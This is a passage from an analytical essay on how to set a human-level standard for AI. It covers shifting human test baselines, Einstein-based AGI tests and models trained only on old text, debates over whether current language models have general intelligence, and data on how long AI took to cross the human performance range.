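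A more serious circularity is that language models estimate the human results that researchers will then use to judge language models. The models learned what people find hard mainly from text, and people who write little or nothing contribute little of it. If a model underestimates what farmers in Indonesia can work out, researchers will think fewer people can do certain tasks than really can, and they will place a machine that can do those tasks too far above the human level. The only way to correct this is to test more people, including in places where researchers seldom test anyone.

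### When the people change

People's test results change over time, so a standard based on how many people succeed changes with them. In *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984), James Flynn compared the scores of people who had taken both an older and a newer intelligence test. Test-makers set the average of each new test at 100, but the same people scored higher on the older tests, because those tests compared them with an earlier, weaker sample. Flynn calculated that Americans had gained 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978. Researchers have since found similar gains in many countries and call them the Flynn effect. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. The gain was about 4 points a decade for reasoning with new material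 and 2 for tests that draw on acquired knowledge.

A gain of 13.8 points is 0.92 standard deviations, so a machine that matched the median American of 1932 and never changed would have been at the 18th percentile by 1978. On the world scale with a base of 10, a task that 10 per cent of people can do is at level 1. If everyone improved by 0.92 standard deviations, about 36 per cent could do it, and its level would fall to 0.44.

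The trend has reversed in some places. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, found that scores on the Norwegian army's test rose by about three points between men born in 1962 and men born in 1975, then fell by about as much among those born over the next fifteen years. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so changes in which families had children can't explain it. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon (2023) studied nearly 400,000 adults who took ICAR online between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning and for letter and number series, the two kinds of question that Romero and colleagues use, but rose for mentally rotating objects. Dworak and colleagues warn that people may have tried less hard over time, or that the mix of people taking the test may have changed.

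The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills measures more everyday abilities. In its 2023 round, about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies took tests of literacy, numeracy and problem solving. On average across the OECD, 26 per cent were at or below Level 1 in literacy, meaning they could manage at most short texts and simple lists. Another 12 per cent reached Level 4 or 5, which involve long and complicated texts. Over the previous decade, adult literacy had improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark. In the United States, the share at or below Level 1 rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023.

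Suppose someone had defined the human level as everything that at least 75 per cent of American adults can do. In 2017 that would have included Level 2 reading, which 81 per cent could do. By 2023 only 72 per cent could, so the definition would no longer have included it, and a machine could have reached the human level without learning to read any better. In Flynn's case the standard would have risen instead, making it harder for a machine to meet.

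The OECD could detect this decline because its levels are criterion-referenced. Level 2 specifies the kinds of text a person must read and what they must find in them, regardless of how many people can do it. A percentile can't show such a change, since half of all people are always above the median. Resetting the average intelligence test score to 100 with every new edition hid the Flynn effect for decades in the same way.

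People's performance also depends on their tools. Genewein and colleagues call human performance "a moving target", because people with better technology and textbooks can do more. If any tool were allowed, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with teams of experts who have only the technology of 2010. *TasteVal* deals with a smaller version of the problem by letting an AI model write the experts' code but not design their experiments.

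The simplest remedy is to date the standard, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with "2025 performance". The human level would then stay the same even if people's reading ability changed by 2050. But a dated standard covers only the tasks that people tried at the time. Nobody in 2040 will be able to test the adults of 2025 on a new kind of task, so researchers will have to place the task on the scale using a rubric that can predict how many of those adults would have succeeded.

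## Einstein and other famous people as test cases

Testing a sample of people takes time and money, so many writers on AI instead use one famous person as the standard, usually Albert Einstein. They may say that a machine has general intelligence once it can do what Einstein did. They also use him as a counterexample, arguing that a definition of general intelligence must be wrong if he or an ordinary adult fails to meet it. Einstein can therefore appear in arguments both for and against a very high standard.

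### What a pass and a failure prove

A condition is sufficient for something if meeting it guarantees the thing, and necessary if the thing is impossible without it. Having a twin is sufficient for having a sibling but not necessary, since most people with siblings have no twin. Being alive is necessary for being a postman but not sufficient.

Being able to do what Einstein did could be a sufficient condition for general intelligence, meaning that anything that can do it is generally intelligent, or a necessary one, meaning that anything that can't is not. Neither claim implies the other, but they are easy to confuse because calling something a "bar" suggests that it must be met.

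If a generally intelligent person fails a test, passing it isn't necessary for general intelligence. To show that passing isn't sufficient, we need an example of something that passes without being intelligent, such as Maudlin's look-up table. So we can reject a definition of general intelligence that requires an ability Einstein lacked, but his lacking it can't show that a machine is intelligent.

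Einstein is a strong counterexample to any definition of general intelligence that he fails, because hardly anyone would deny that he had it. But he can't be used against a definition that requires a revolution in physics, because he meets it. An ordinary adult is a counterexample to that definition and many others, though critics of the argument can more easily reply that "AGI" was never about ordinary adults.

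Passing a test can also be strong evidence without being proof. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 million generally intelligent beings could find a theory like general relativity, and that one in 10 billion things without general intelligence would find it by chance. A pass is then 100 times as likely from something generally intelligent, so it should move a person from even odds to about 99 per cent sure. A failure is almost equally likely either way, so it lowers the probability from 50 per cent by only about a quarter of a millionth of a percentage point.

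Those numbers assume the machine has had the same opportunities as a randomly chosen person, which may be too lenient. A machine that has read every physics journal and can do centuries of work in a week has advantages that Einstein didn't have as a patent clerk. If half of all generally intelligent machines with those advantages would succeed, and 1 per cent of other machines would, a failure would lower the probability that a machine is generally intelligent from one in two to about one in three. Failure can therefore be evidence against general intelligence, but only with an argument about what a generally intelligent machine should be able to achieve, which Einstein's example doesn't provide.

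### Two tests named after Einstein

In India in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." Taken literally, this means that passing the test would be sufficient for AGI. Elsewhere Hassabis has listed the ability to invent hypotheses such as relativity among the things AGI needs and current systems lack, which makes that ability necessary too. Zaruko's commentary *The Einstein Test* uses his proposal to argue that AGI is not imminent, a conclusion that depends on the ability being necessary.

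Hassabis has also set a wider bar. *Google DeepMind CEO*, from heise online, reports him saying that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have, "And I mean all." He thinks that for AI to benefit humanity, it must help bring about breakthroughs, which would take a new Einstein or, in the arts, a Picasso or a Mozart. Einstein fails the pooled standard of having every human ability, since he played the violin but was not a notable composer. A machine that did exactly what Einstein did would be AGI by one of Hassabis's statements but not by the other. Hassabis could answer that any system able to find general relativity would also have the remaining abilities. Perhaps it would, but Einstein didn't have them, and current models' abilities are more uneven than people's.

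In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published a more detailed proposal, also called the Einstein test. It has four steps:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen. It gives the system everything people knew before the breakthrough and nothing they learned afterwards.
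3. The testers explain what puzzled scientists at the time, without hinting at which facts would turn out to matter.
4. Another team of experts acts as a research assistant. When the system asks for an experiment, the team supplies the result, provided that people could have done the experiment in that period.

The run ends when the system reports success, asserts a wrong answer, or gives up. To pass, the system must produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

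Benrimoh and his co-authors offer this as a test of transformative science, "of the kind that only a few celebrated humans have achieved", and they don't say that a system which passes is AGI. Nearly everyone would fail the test, but that is no more an objection to it than to an Olympic qualifying time, which isn't meant to define the ability to run.

The difficulties are practical, and the five authors admit many of them. They leave open how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce and how much time it gets. A tester can also easily give away part of the answer, as their own example shows. For special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation is a consequence of the theory, and nobody had observed it in 1905.

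The protocol's rule for ending a run would have stopped Einstein two years before he found the right equations for gravity. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a set of equations that were wrong. As Zahavy (2026) recounts in *LLMs can't jump*, Einstein at first believed that only details remained, so under the protocol he had asserted an incorrect answer.

### Models that have read only old books

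Nobody can give either test to an existing commercial model, because its training data already includes many accounts of relativity. Disguising the question doesn't reliably help. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) pairs of rival explanations from science. The model had to identify which of the two was the reinterpretation, such as Einstein's account rather than the older ether theory. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent with the names replaced, which is no better than guessing. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable even when its symbols are renamed.

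Memorization can't explain the whole drop, though. The researchers invented two of the five pairs, so these were presumably not in the model's training data, but its accuracy on them also fell, from 83 to 25 per cent. Meaningful names must help a model in some way besides triggering recall of the answer.

A cleaner method is to train a new model only on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes the attempt. Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. On the photoelectric effect, the model once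 answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible imitations of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena fitted together.

Even the good answer is hard to interpret. Newton thought that light consisted of particles, and nineteenth-century books still described his theory, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. If the model had succeeded with the lift, Hla would still have supplied the most original step.

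In *Introducing talkie*, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford (2026) describe a larger model they built, talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases published by the end of 1930. They mention Hassabis's question but report no test on relativity, which was famous long before 1930. They have later discoveries in mind, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also tested the model on Python, a programming language from the 1990s. After seeing a few examples, it could write one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that shifts each letter forward by five places, it wrote the one that shifts them back by changing a plus to a minus. This is a modest achievement, but the model can't have remembered the answer from its training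 text.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained their own model and compared it with these two and a small modern one. The science questions come from school tests, and guessing gets about 25 per cent. The last column gives the share of events before each model's cutoff that its conversational version could explain and date correctly.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier school science | Harder school science | Past events recalled |
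|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% | 6% |
| Luo and colleagues' model | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% | 6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | not tested |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. A student with those scores would not discover general relativity either, so the model's failure to discover it was almost certain in advance, and we can learn little from it about language models in general.

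Part of the gap comes from the modern wording of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of everyday reasoning questions in the prose of the 1800s, Hla's model scored 36 per cent instead of 32, and Qwen scored 54 instead of 66. Bad scans do more damage. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Some simple cleaning raised that to 70 per cent. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

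### Knowledge from after the cutoff

Later knowledge also gets in by other routes. An early version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the current one has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that their 1913 model could explain the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to journals that the library had catalogued under the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be listed with an Edwardian date. Another source of contamination in Hla's model was its conversational training, which used answers written by modern language models.

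The measured rate of leakage is low. Under lenient marking, talkie's answers showed knowledge of 53 per cent of the events before its cutoff and 0.9 per cent of those after it. But one page about curved space would spoil Hassabis's test, and nobody can check hundreds of billions of words for it. A low rate is also poor evidence of clean data when a model reproduces little of what it was trained on. Hla's model could explain and date only 6 per cent of the events before 1900, so its answers might well not reveal a leaked page either.

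Anyone who wants to run the test with a stronger model needs more text, but the supply of old text is limited and a larger collection is harder to keep clean. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to match the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. Current models are far better at physics than that one. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed six widely used physics tests on which leading models had scored as low as 30 per cent. After they repaired the faulty questions, scores rose as high as 94 per cent, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Of 250 answers that the tests had marked wrong, only 12 were real mistakes in physics.

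Answering questions with known answers is a different skill from inventing a theory. Still, the failure of the small historical models is almost no evidence of what a model as capable as today's would do if it were trained on text that never mentioned Einstein.

### Whether a language model can invent the premises

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that more text and more parameters won't help. His argument runs as follows:

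1. A scientist goes from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, and then from the axioms to consequences that can be checked.
2. Einstein could not have reached the axioms of general relativity by induction, which means generalising from data, because the data gave him no reason to give up Newton's theory.
3. He could not have reached them by deduction, because deduction starts from axioms.
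4. So he reached them by abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. He did it by imagining what an observer in free fall would feel.
5. A language model handles words and symbols and has no physical experience to imagine with.
6. So a language model cannot invent the axioms of a theory like general relativity.

The history supports the second premise. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on, to about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory agreed very well with observation. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had very little left to correct.

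Even with plenty of data, a system can predict well without learning the underlying principle. Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues trained a model on orbits from many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each system. Its training data included no physics texts, so the result is a caution about prediction in general and not a finding about language models.

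The weakest step in Zahavy's argument is the last one, which concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing such axioms. Zahavy's argument requires bodily imagination to be necessary, but if Einstein reached his axioms by imagining a fall, his case shows at most that it was enough. The written record also contains countless descriptions of what it is like to fall, to ride in a lift or to stand on a moving ship, and nobody knows whether reading them is a good enough substitute.

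Zahavy treats the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of abduction, because the solver sees too few examples to rely on statistics and has no instructions to reason from. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current models can do some abduction. Zahavy could reply that the puzzles involve no physical sensation. But then machines would lack only Einstein's particular way of reaching a hypothesis, and Zahavy would still have to show that other ways are less effective.

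Zahavy's argument is also weaker against Hassabis's test than it first appears. Einstein had the idea about free fall in 1907 and published it soon afterwards in a review article in German. A model trained on everything published up to 1911 would have that article in its training data, so it wouldn't need to invent the premise. Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915. By his own account, then, the training data would already contain much of what machines can't come up with themselves. A model trained only on English text, like talkie, might still have to find the premise, so the difficulty of the test depends on the language of the training data.

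Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, reach a milder conclusion. They too think that AI lacks the ability to pose the right questions and invent guiding principles, but they expect that researchers could supply it. They observe that AI in physics has developed in the opposite order to physics itself. People began by predicting patterns, then found laws such as Kepler's, and later built theories on principles. AI's early successes in physics were programs that searched for equations, while recent ones, such as AlphaFold for the shapes of proteins and GraphCast for the weather, predict extremely well but explain little. This claim is about what people have chosen to build, so it is easier to defend than a claim about what no language model could do. Zahavy is not entirely pessimistic either, since he thinks that simulated worlds in which a system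 can act might provide the experience that text lacks.

### The mathematics of 2026

When an AI rediscovers a known result, people will always suspect that it had seen the answer. But AI has now solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved. In May 2026 an AI refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed eighty years earlier. In September OpenAI disclosed its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

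Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be a poor requirement for general intelligence. Einstein would have failed it, and so would every mathematician to date, yet nobody would conclude that humans lack general intelligence. The proof is more appealing as a sufficient condition, because it would be very strong evidence of mathematical ability. It is less clear whether it would also be strong evidence of ability outside mathematics.

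These results don't fully refute Zahavy. He had already conceded that machines were rapidly mastering deduction, and people had supplied the question in each case. But a hard proof usually takes new concepts as well as long chains of reasoning. Mullainathan, whose orbit experiment supports Zahavy's argument, regards the refutation of Erdős as a real conceptual advance. His reason, 张 reports, is that the AI introduced some small new abstractions on the way to the answer. 张 adds that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. If Zahavy is right that mathematics also needs inventive jumps, made within abstract structures instead of a physical world, then machines have started to make small ones.

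Choosing a question is a different skill from answering one. Hassabis has asked whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could have invented Go. Einstein decided to replace a theory of gravity that almost everybody was satisfied with, and no machine has done anything comparable. Very few people have either. Most scientists spend their careers on questions that somebody else posed.

### Hindsight, luck and help

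A test based on one historical success depends on the peculiarities of that case. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune where he said it would be. He later explained the drift in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but he was wrong. A machine with a 1911 cutoff that proposed a hidden planet would fail Hassabis's test, even though it used the reasoning that had made Le Verrier famous. It would also fail if it came up with the theory of gravity that the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published in 1912 and 1913, although Einstein took that theory seriously and only later observations ruled it out.

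Hindsight creates the opposite problem with special relativity. An experiment in 1887 had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected signal. His equations for converting between moving observers were essentially those Einstein derived in 1905, but Einstein changed their meaning. Henri Poincaré had spoken of a "fictitious time" for moving observers, and Einstein said it was simply time. If the test for a machine is to produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, then by the same test Lorentz might pass on special relativity, while Einstein, with his false start of 1913, would fail on general relativity.

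Einstein was lucky as well. In 1914 the astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to Crimea to photograph an eclipse and measure how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. The First World War broke out, and the Russians arrested him before he could take a picture. Einstein's prediction was then about half the correct figure, so a successful expedition would have counted against him. He had corrected it by 1919, when British astronomers made the measurement and he became world famous.

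Einstein also had help. He began to think about gravity because Johannes Stark had commissioned a review article from him. Grossmann introduced him to the mathematics of curved spaces. In November 1915, while the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem, Einstein submitted a paper every week for four weeks. His achievements were partly the work of a group, so a test that compares one machine with them sets a standard somewhere between a single outstanding person and humankind as a whole.

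A reputation made in one field is also weak evidence of ability in others. When Israel offered Einstein its presidency in 1952, he declined, saying he had neither the aptitude nor the experience for dealing with people. Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace, but he refused to believe in quasicrystals, solids with an ordered pattern that never repeats. In 1985 he argued that Dan Shechtman, who had reported them the year before, had been looking at ordinary crystals that had grown together. Shechtman was right, and later won a Nobel Prize himself. A benchmark of "as good as Pauling" would have to specify the subject and the time.

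When a famous person is used as a counterexample, the argument needs only one clear case of general intelligence. The person is still a clear case even if they were lucky, had good friends and were hopeless at politics.

### Einstein, the average adult and the child

The best-known argument of this kind is the one that Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks published in *Nature* in February 2026. In outline:

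1. Children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, at different levels and with different strengths.
2. So general intelligence cannot require anything that some of them lack, such as freedom from error, mastery of every subject or a great discovery.
3. People recognise it in each other from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, and no single test is decisive.
4. The same evidence should count in the same way for a machine.
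5. Current language models supply as much of this evidence as most people do, or more.
6. So current language models have general intelligence.

They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson summarises in a University of California account of the article.

| Tier | Evidence | Verdict on leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
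| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few people meet it |

For the lowest tier, they had a recent result from their own university. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real people. "Superhuman" is an odd name for the top tier, since Einstein, a human, reached it. But they were right not to require that tier, because a test that only a genius can pass would exclude nearly everyone.

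The example of the child shows that general intelligence doesn't require expertise, and the example of Einstein shows that even a genius doesn't master everything. Together they rule out many definitions of general intelligence. But they can't establish the argument's conclusion, because ruling out false requirements doesn't show that a machine meets the true ones. Chen's own summary is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." The support for that claim comes from the third, fourth and fifth steps of the argument.

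Maudlin's best reply, in the discussion at Daily Nous, addresses the fourth. In a grocer's shop, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. It would not be enough if you knew that many people had been working hard to make imitation fruit, and that this apple might be one of theirs. Similarly, when a person gives a good answer, we already know that a human brain produced it. That knowledge is a legitimate part of the evidence, so it is ordinary caution, not prejudice, to treat a machine's identical answer as weaker evidence.

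This is a strong argument for testing machines harder than people, but a weaker one for thinking they could never pass. A suspicious shopper can cut the apple open and taste it. Imitations tend to fail tests their makers didn't foresee, and proving an open conjecture is about as unforeseen as a test can be. Maudlin would answer that a big enough look-up table could still contain the proof, so output alone can never be enough. This is correct as a point about definitions but carries little weight as a point about evidence, since he accepts that such a table would be far too large to build.

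*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, another reply, argues more broadly that performance on tasks, even correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and that the recent claims succeed only by redefining AGI. The objection about redefinition is partly fair, because many people did use the term for something more than Chen and his co-authors require. The objection about evidence depends on what "sufficient" means. If it means conclusive, no child has ever given sufficient evidence of general intelligence either. If it means strong enough to believe, the critics need to say what further evidence would persuade them, and why people don't have to provide it.

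Will Conner, another contributor at Daily Nous, found a gap in the method. He wrote that a generally intelligent system plausibly must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them flexibly. Chen and his co-authors accept that current models don't set their own goals, but answer that an oracle that spoke only when consulted could still be intelligent. Conner thought this answer was far too quick. A counterexample can rule out a requirement only if it is a clear case of general intelligence that doesn't meet the requirement. Some people know no physics and others can't read, so neither ability can be required. But the child, the average adult and Einstein all form their own goals and have bodies. To argue that general intelligence requires neither, Chen and his co-authors have to use imaginary cases, such as the oracle or an alien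 that communicates by radio, and a sceptic can refuse to call those generally intelligent.

Their one real example is Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser. He shows that a person can think brilliantly while hardly able to move. But he could walk and use his hands normally until he was about twenty, and he chose his own problems to the end, so he is not an example of a mind that never had a body or goals. Daniel Story, in the same discussion, also noticed that Chen and his co-authors first define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later call it a human-centred bias to demand tasks that involve moving about in the world. If finding the cups in a stranger's kitchen is a cognitive task, their definition includes it, regardless of what an alien communicating by radio can do.

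## The line from the least able person to Einstein

A child, an average adult and Einstein may all have general intelligence, as Chen and colleagues say, but still be close together or far apart in ability. If they are close together, a machine that matches an average adult has almost matched Einstein, and it hardly matters which of the two sets the standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, took the view that they are close together in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that people in everyday life picture a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, but that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two apart. He drew a longer line that ran from mouse to chimpanzee to village idiot to Einstein, with all four bunched near the left and a lot of empty space to the right.

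The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved the right-hand side for things like Jupiter-sized computers. He admitted that these came from science fiction and were not evidence. Yudkowsky (2008) also used the comparison in a book chapter on AI and global risk, and Nick Bostrom repeated it in *Superintelligence* in 2014.

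People who cite the picture usually have three claims in mind:

1. A single line of intelligence runs through mice, chimpanzees, people and machines.
2. All people occupy a short stretch of that line.
3. Machines will cross that stretch quickly.

Yudkowsky's essay assumes the first claim and argues for the second. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* disputes the first. The third doesn't follow from the other two, because machines will cross a short distance quickly only if they keep improving at the same pace and the distance between people reflects the engineering work needed to cross it.

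Bostrom used the picture to explain why progress might take people by surprise. A machine that advances from mouse to chimpanzee seems stupid throughout, so few people notice the advance, and then it soon passes everyone they know. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, replied that this explains how people could mistake fast progress for slow progress, but gives no reason to expect fast progress.

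### The argument from shared brain design

The main argument for a short stretch, and for a quick crossing, is about how brains are built:

1. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by a few genetic "engine tweaks".
2. So their brains are far closer in design to each other than either is to a chimpanzee's.
3. The work needed to improve a machine depends on how much its design has to change.
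4. So engineers who have matched the village idiot will need little more work to match Einstein.

Yudkowsky's essay contains only the first two steps. The list of parts weakly supports the second step, since chimpanzees also have all three. But a chimpanzee's brain is less than half the size of a small human brain.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejected the third step. The smartest people may have better copies of the same design, not a better design. Grace compared people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to mend. Someone whose first car crawls at the same speed may still need two centuries of engineering to build a rocket car. Similarly, harmful mutations could make some people much less able than others, however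 hard it is to design a good brain. Grace added that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of dead people years ago and was not about to overtake the living. A reader objected that dead brains lack the most important thing, electrical activity. Grace agreed, and said the example was meant to show that brains can look alike and still differ in what matters.

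This is a good reply to the argument as it stands, but it fits current AI less well than it fitted the AI of 2015. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, but with more than 100 times as many parameters and much more training text, and it was far more capable. OpenAI got from one to the other without repairing a broken model or inventing a new design. If people differ in roughly the way those two models do, extra computing power might take a machine across the human range quickly.

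### The case for a wide range

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that people's abilities vary widely, judging by what they achieve. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

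The runners show that people with a shared design can perform very differently. The other examples are harder to interpret because the spread in scores depends on the test. Putnam entrants' scores vary widely, but nearly all of them would get full marks in primary-school arithmetic. AI Impacts concedes that there is no general measure for all possible minds, and that the large differences may come from learning rather than underlying ability.

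Records of how long machines took to get from beginner to champion are more direct evidence on the third claim. AI Impacts, which Grace co-founded, collected several.

| Task | Beginner or lower level | Top level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Eye disease in photographs | 1996 | 2016 | 20 |
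| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess is the best-documented case because players have Elo ratings, calculated from their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program had a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957, and in 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any human has had. The 1957 rating comes from an unsourced graph. Programs gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, so the level of the best human made no visible difference to their progress.

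The dates for Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) rest on informed guesses about early programs, which didn't play in rated tournaments. AI Impacts describes its data for draughts, in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, as somewhat unreliable. The end date for draughts is the year the program Chinook won the world title, though it never beat Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of cancer after six drawn games.

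The StarCraft figure also overstates the machine's progress. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends the crossing in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional at this fast-moving war game. Ten months later, DeepMind said that AlphaStar could defeat 99.8 per cent of players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019). If a million people played, 2,000 would still be better than AlphaStar. The result also depends on how fast the machine is allowed to give commands.

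Aysja Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says that programs that look for eye damage caused by diabetes took about ten years to cross the range of human performance, but the dates she gives, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. The programs started just below the level of specialists. The first one found 88 per cent of cases, more than the specialists' average of 82, but it raised more false alarms.

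The one range that AI crossed quickly has the weakest evidence for its lower mark. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at which of a thousand categories a photograph belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its lower mark from the median score of five people, including friends of the researchers, which was 81 per cent. The upper mark, 94.9 per cent, came from one person who had studied the categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. The three years AI took to cross this range therefore reflect the difference between untrained people and someone who had learned the category names.

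### How the cases were chosen

These tasks are not a random sample. AI Impacts first listed five cases "that we know of", mostly board games, and had not looked properly at arithmetic or poker. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) estimated that machines took about two decades to cross the human range in backgammon, and mentioned some quicker crossings, such as arithmetic and easy board games. Machines passed everybody at arithmetic so early and so completely that hardly anyone thinks of it as crossing the human range.

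Two kinds of selection make crossings look long. People hold contests in games that reward years of practice, which widens the gap between weak and strong players. And, as a reader of Scott Alexander's blog remarked, people compare themselves with machines only where both sides have a chance. But a list of completed crossings can also make crossings look too short, because it leaves out tasks on which machines have stayed in the human range for decades. The starting date is often missing too, because researchers test some programs only against experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found. The list shows that slow crossings are common in serious games, but not how long the average task takes.

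### Alexander's four explanations

Alexander once found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and used Go to support it. Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children to beating the world's best players, and six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a champion. After seeing Grace's data, he asked in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) how machines could take decades to cross the range of human ability when human brains are nearly identical, and considered four answers.

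The first explanation is Grace's, that harmful mutations keep people spread out in ability. Alexander replied that this doesn't solve the larger puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein. Mutations also explain the chess data poorly. A child whose rating rises from 800 to 1800 has the same genes throughout, so practice must account for much of the range. A commenter under Grace's post on slow crossings made a similar point and suggested comparing people and machines with no special training in the task. That would better test how widely general ability varies, but nobody ran that comparison for chess.

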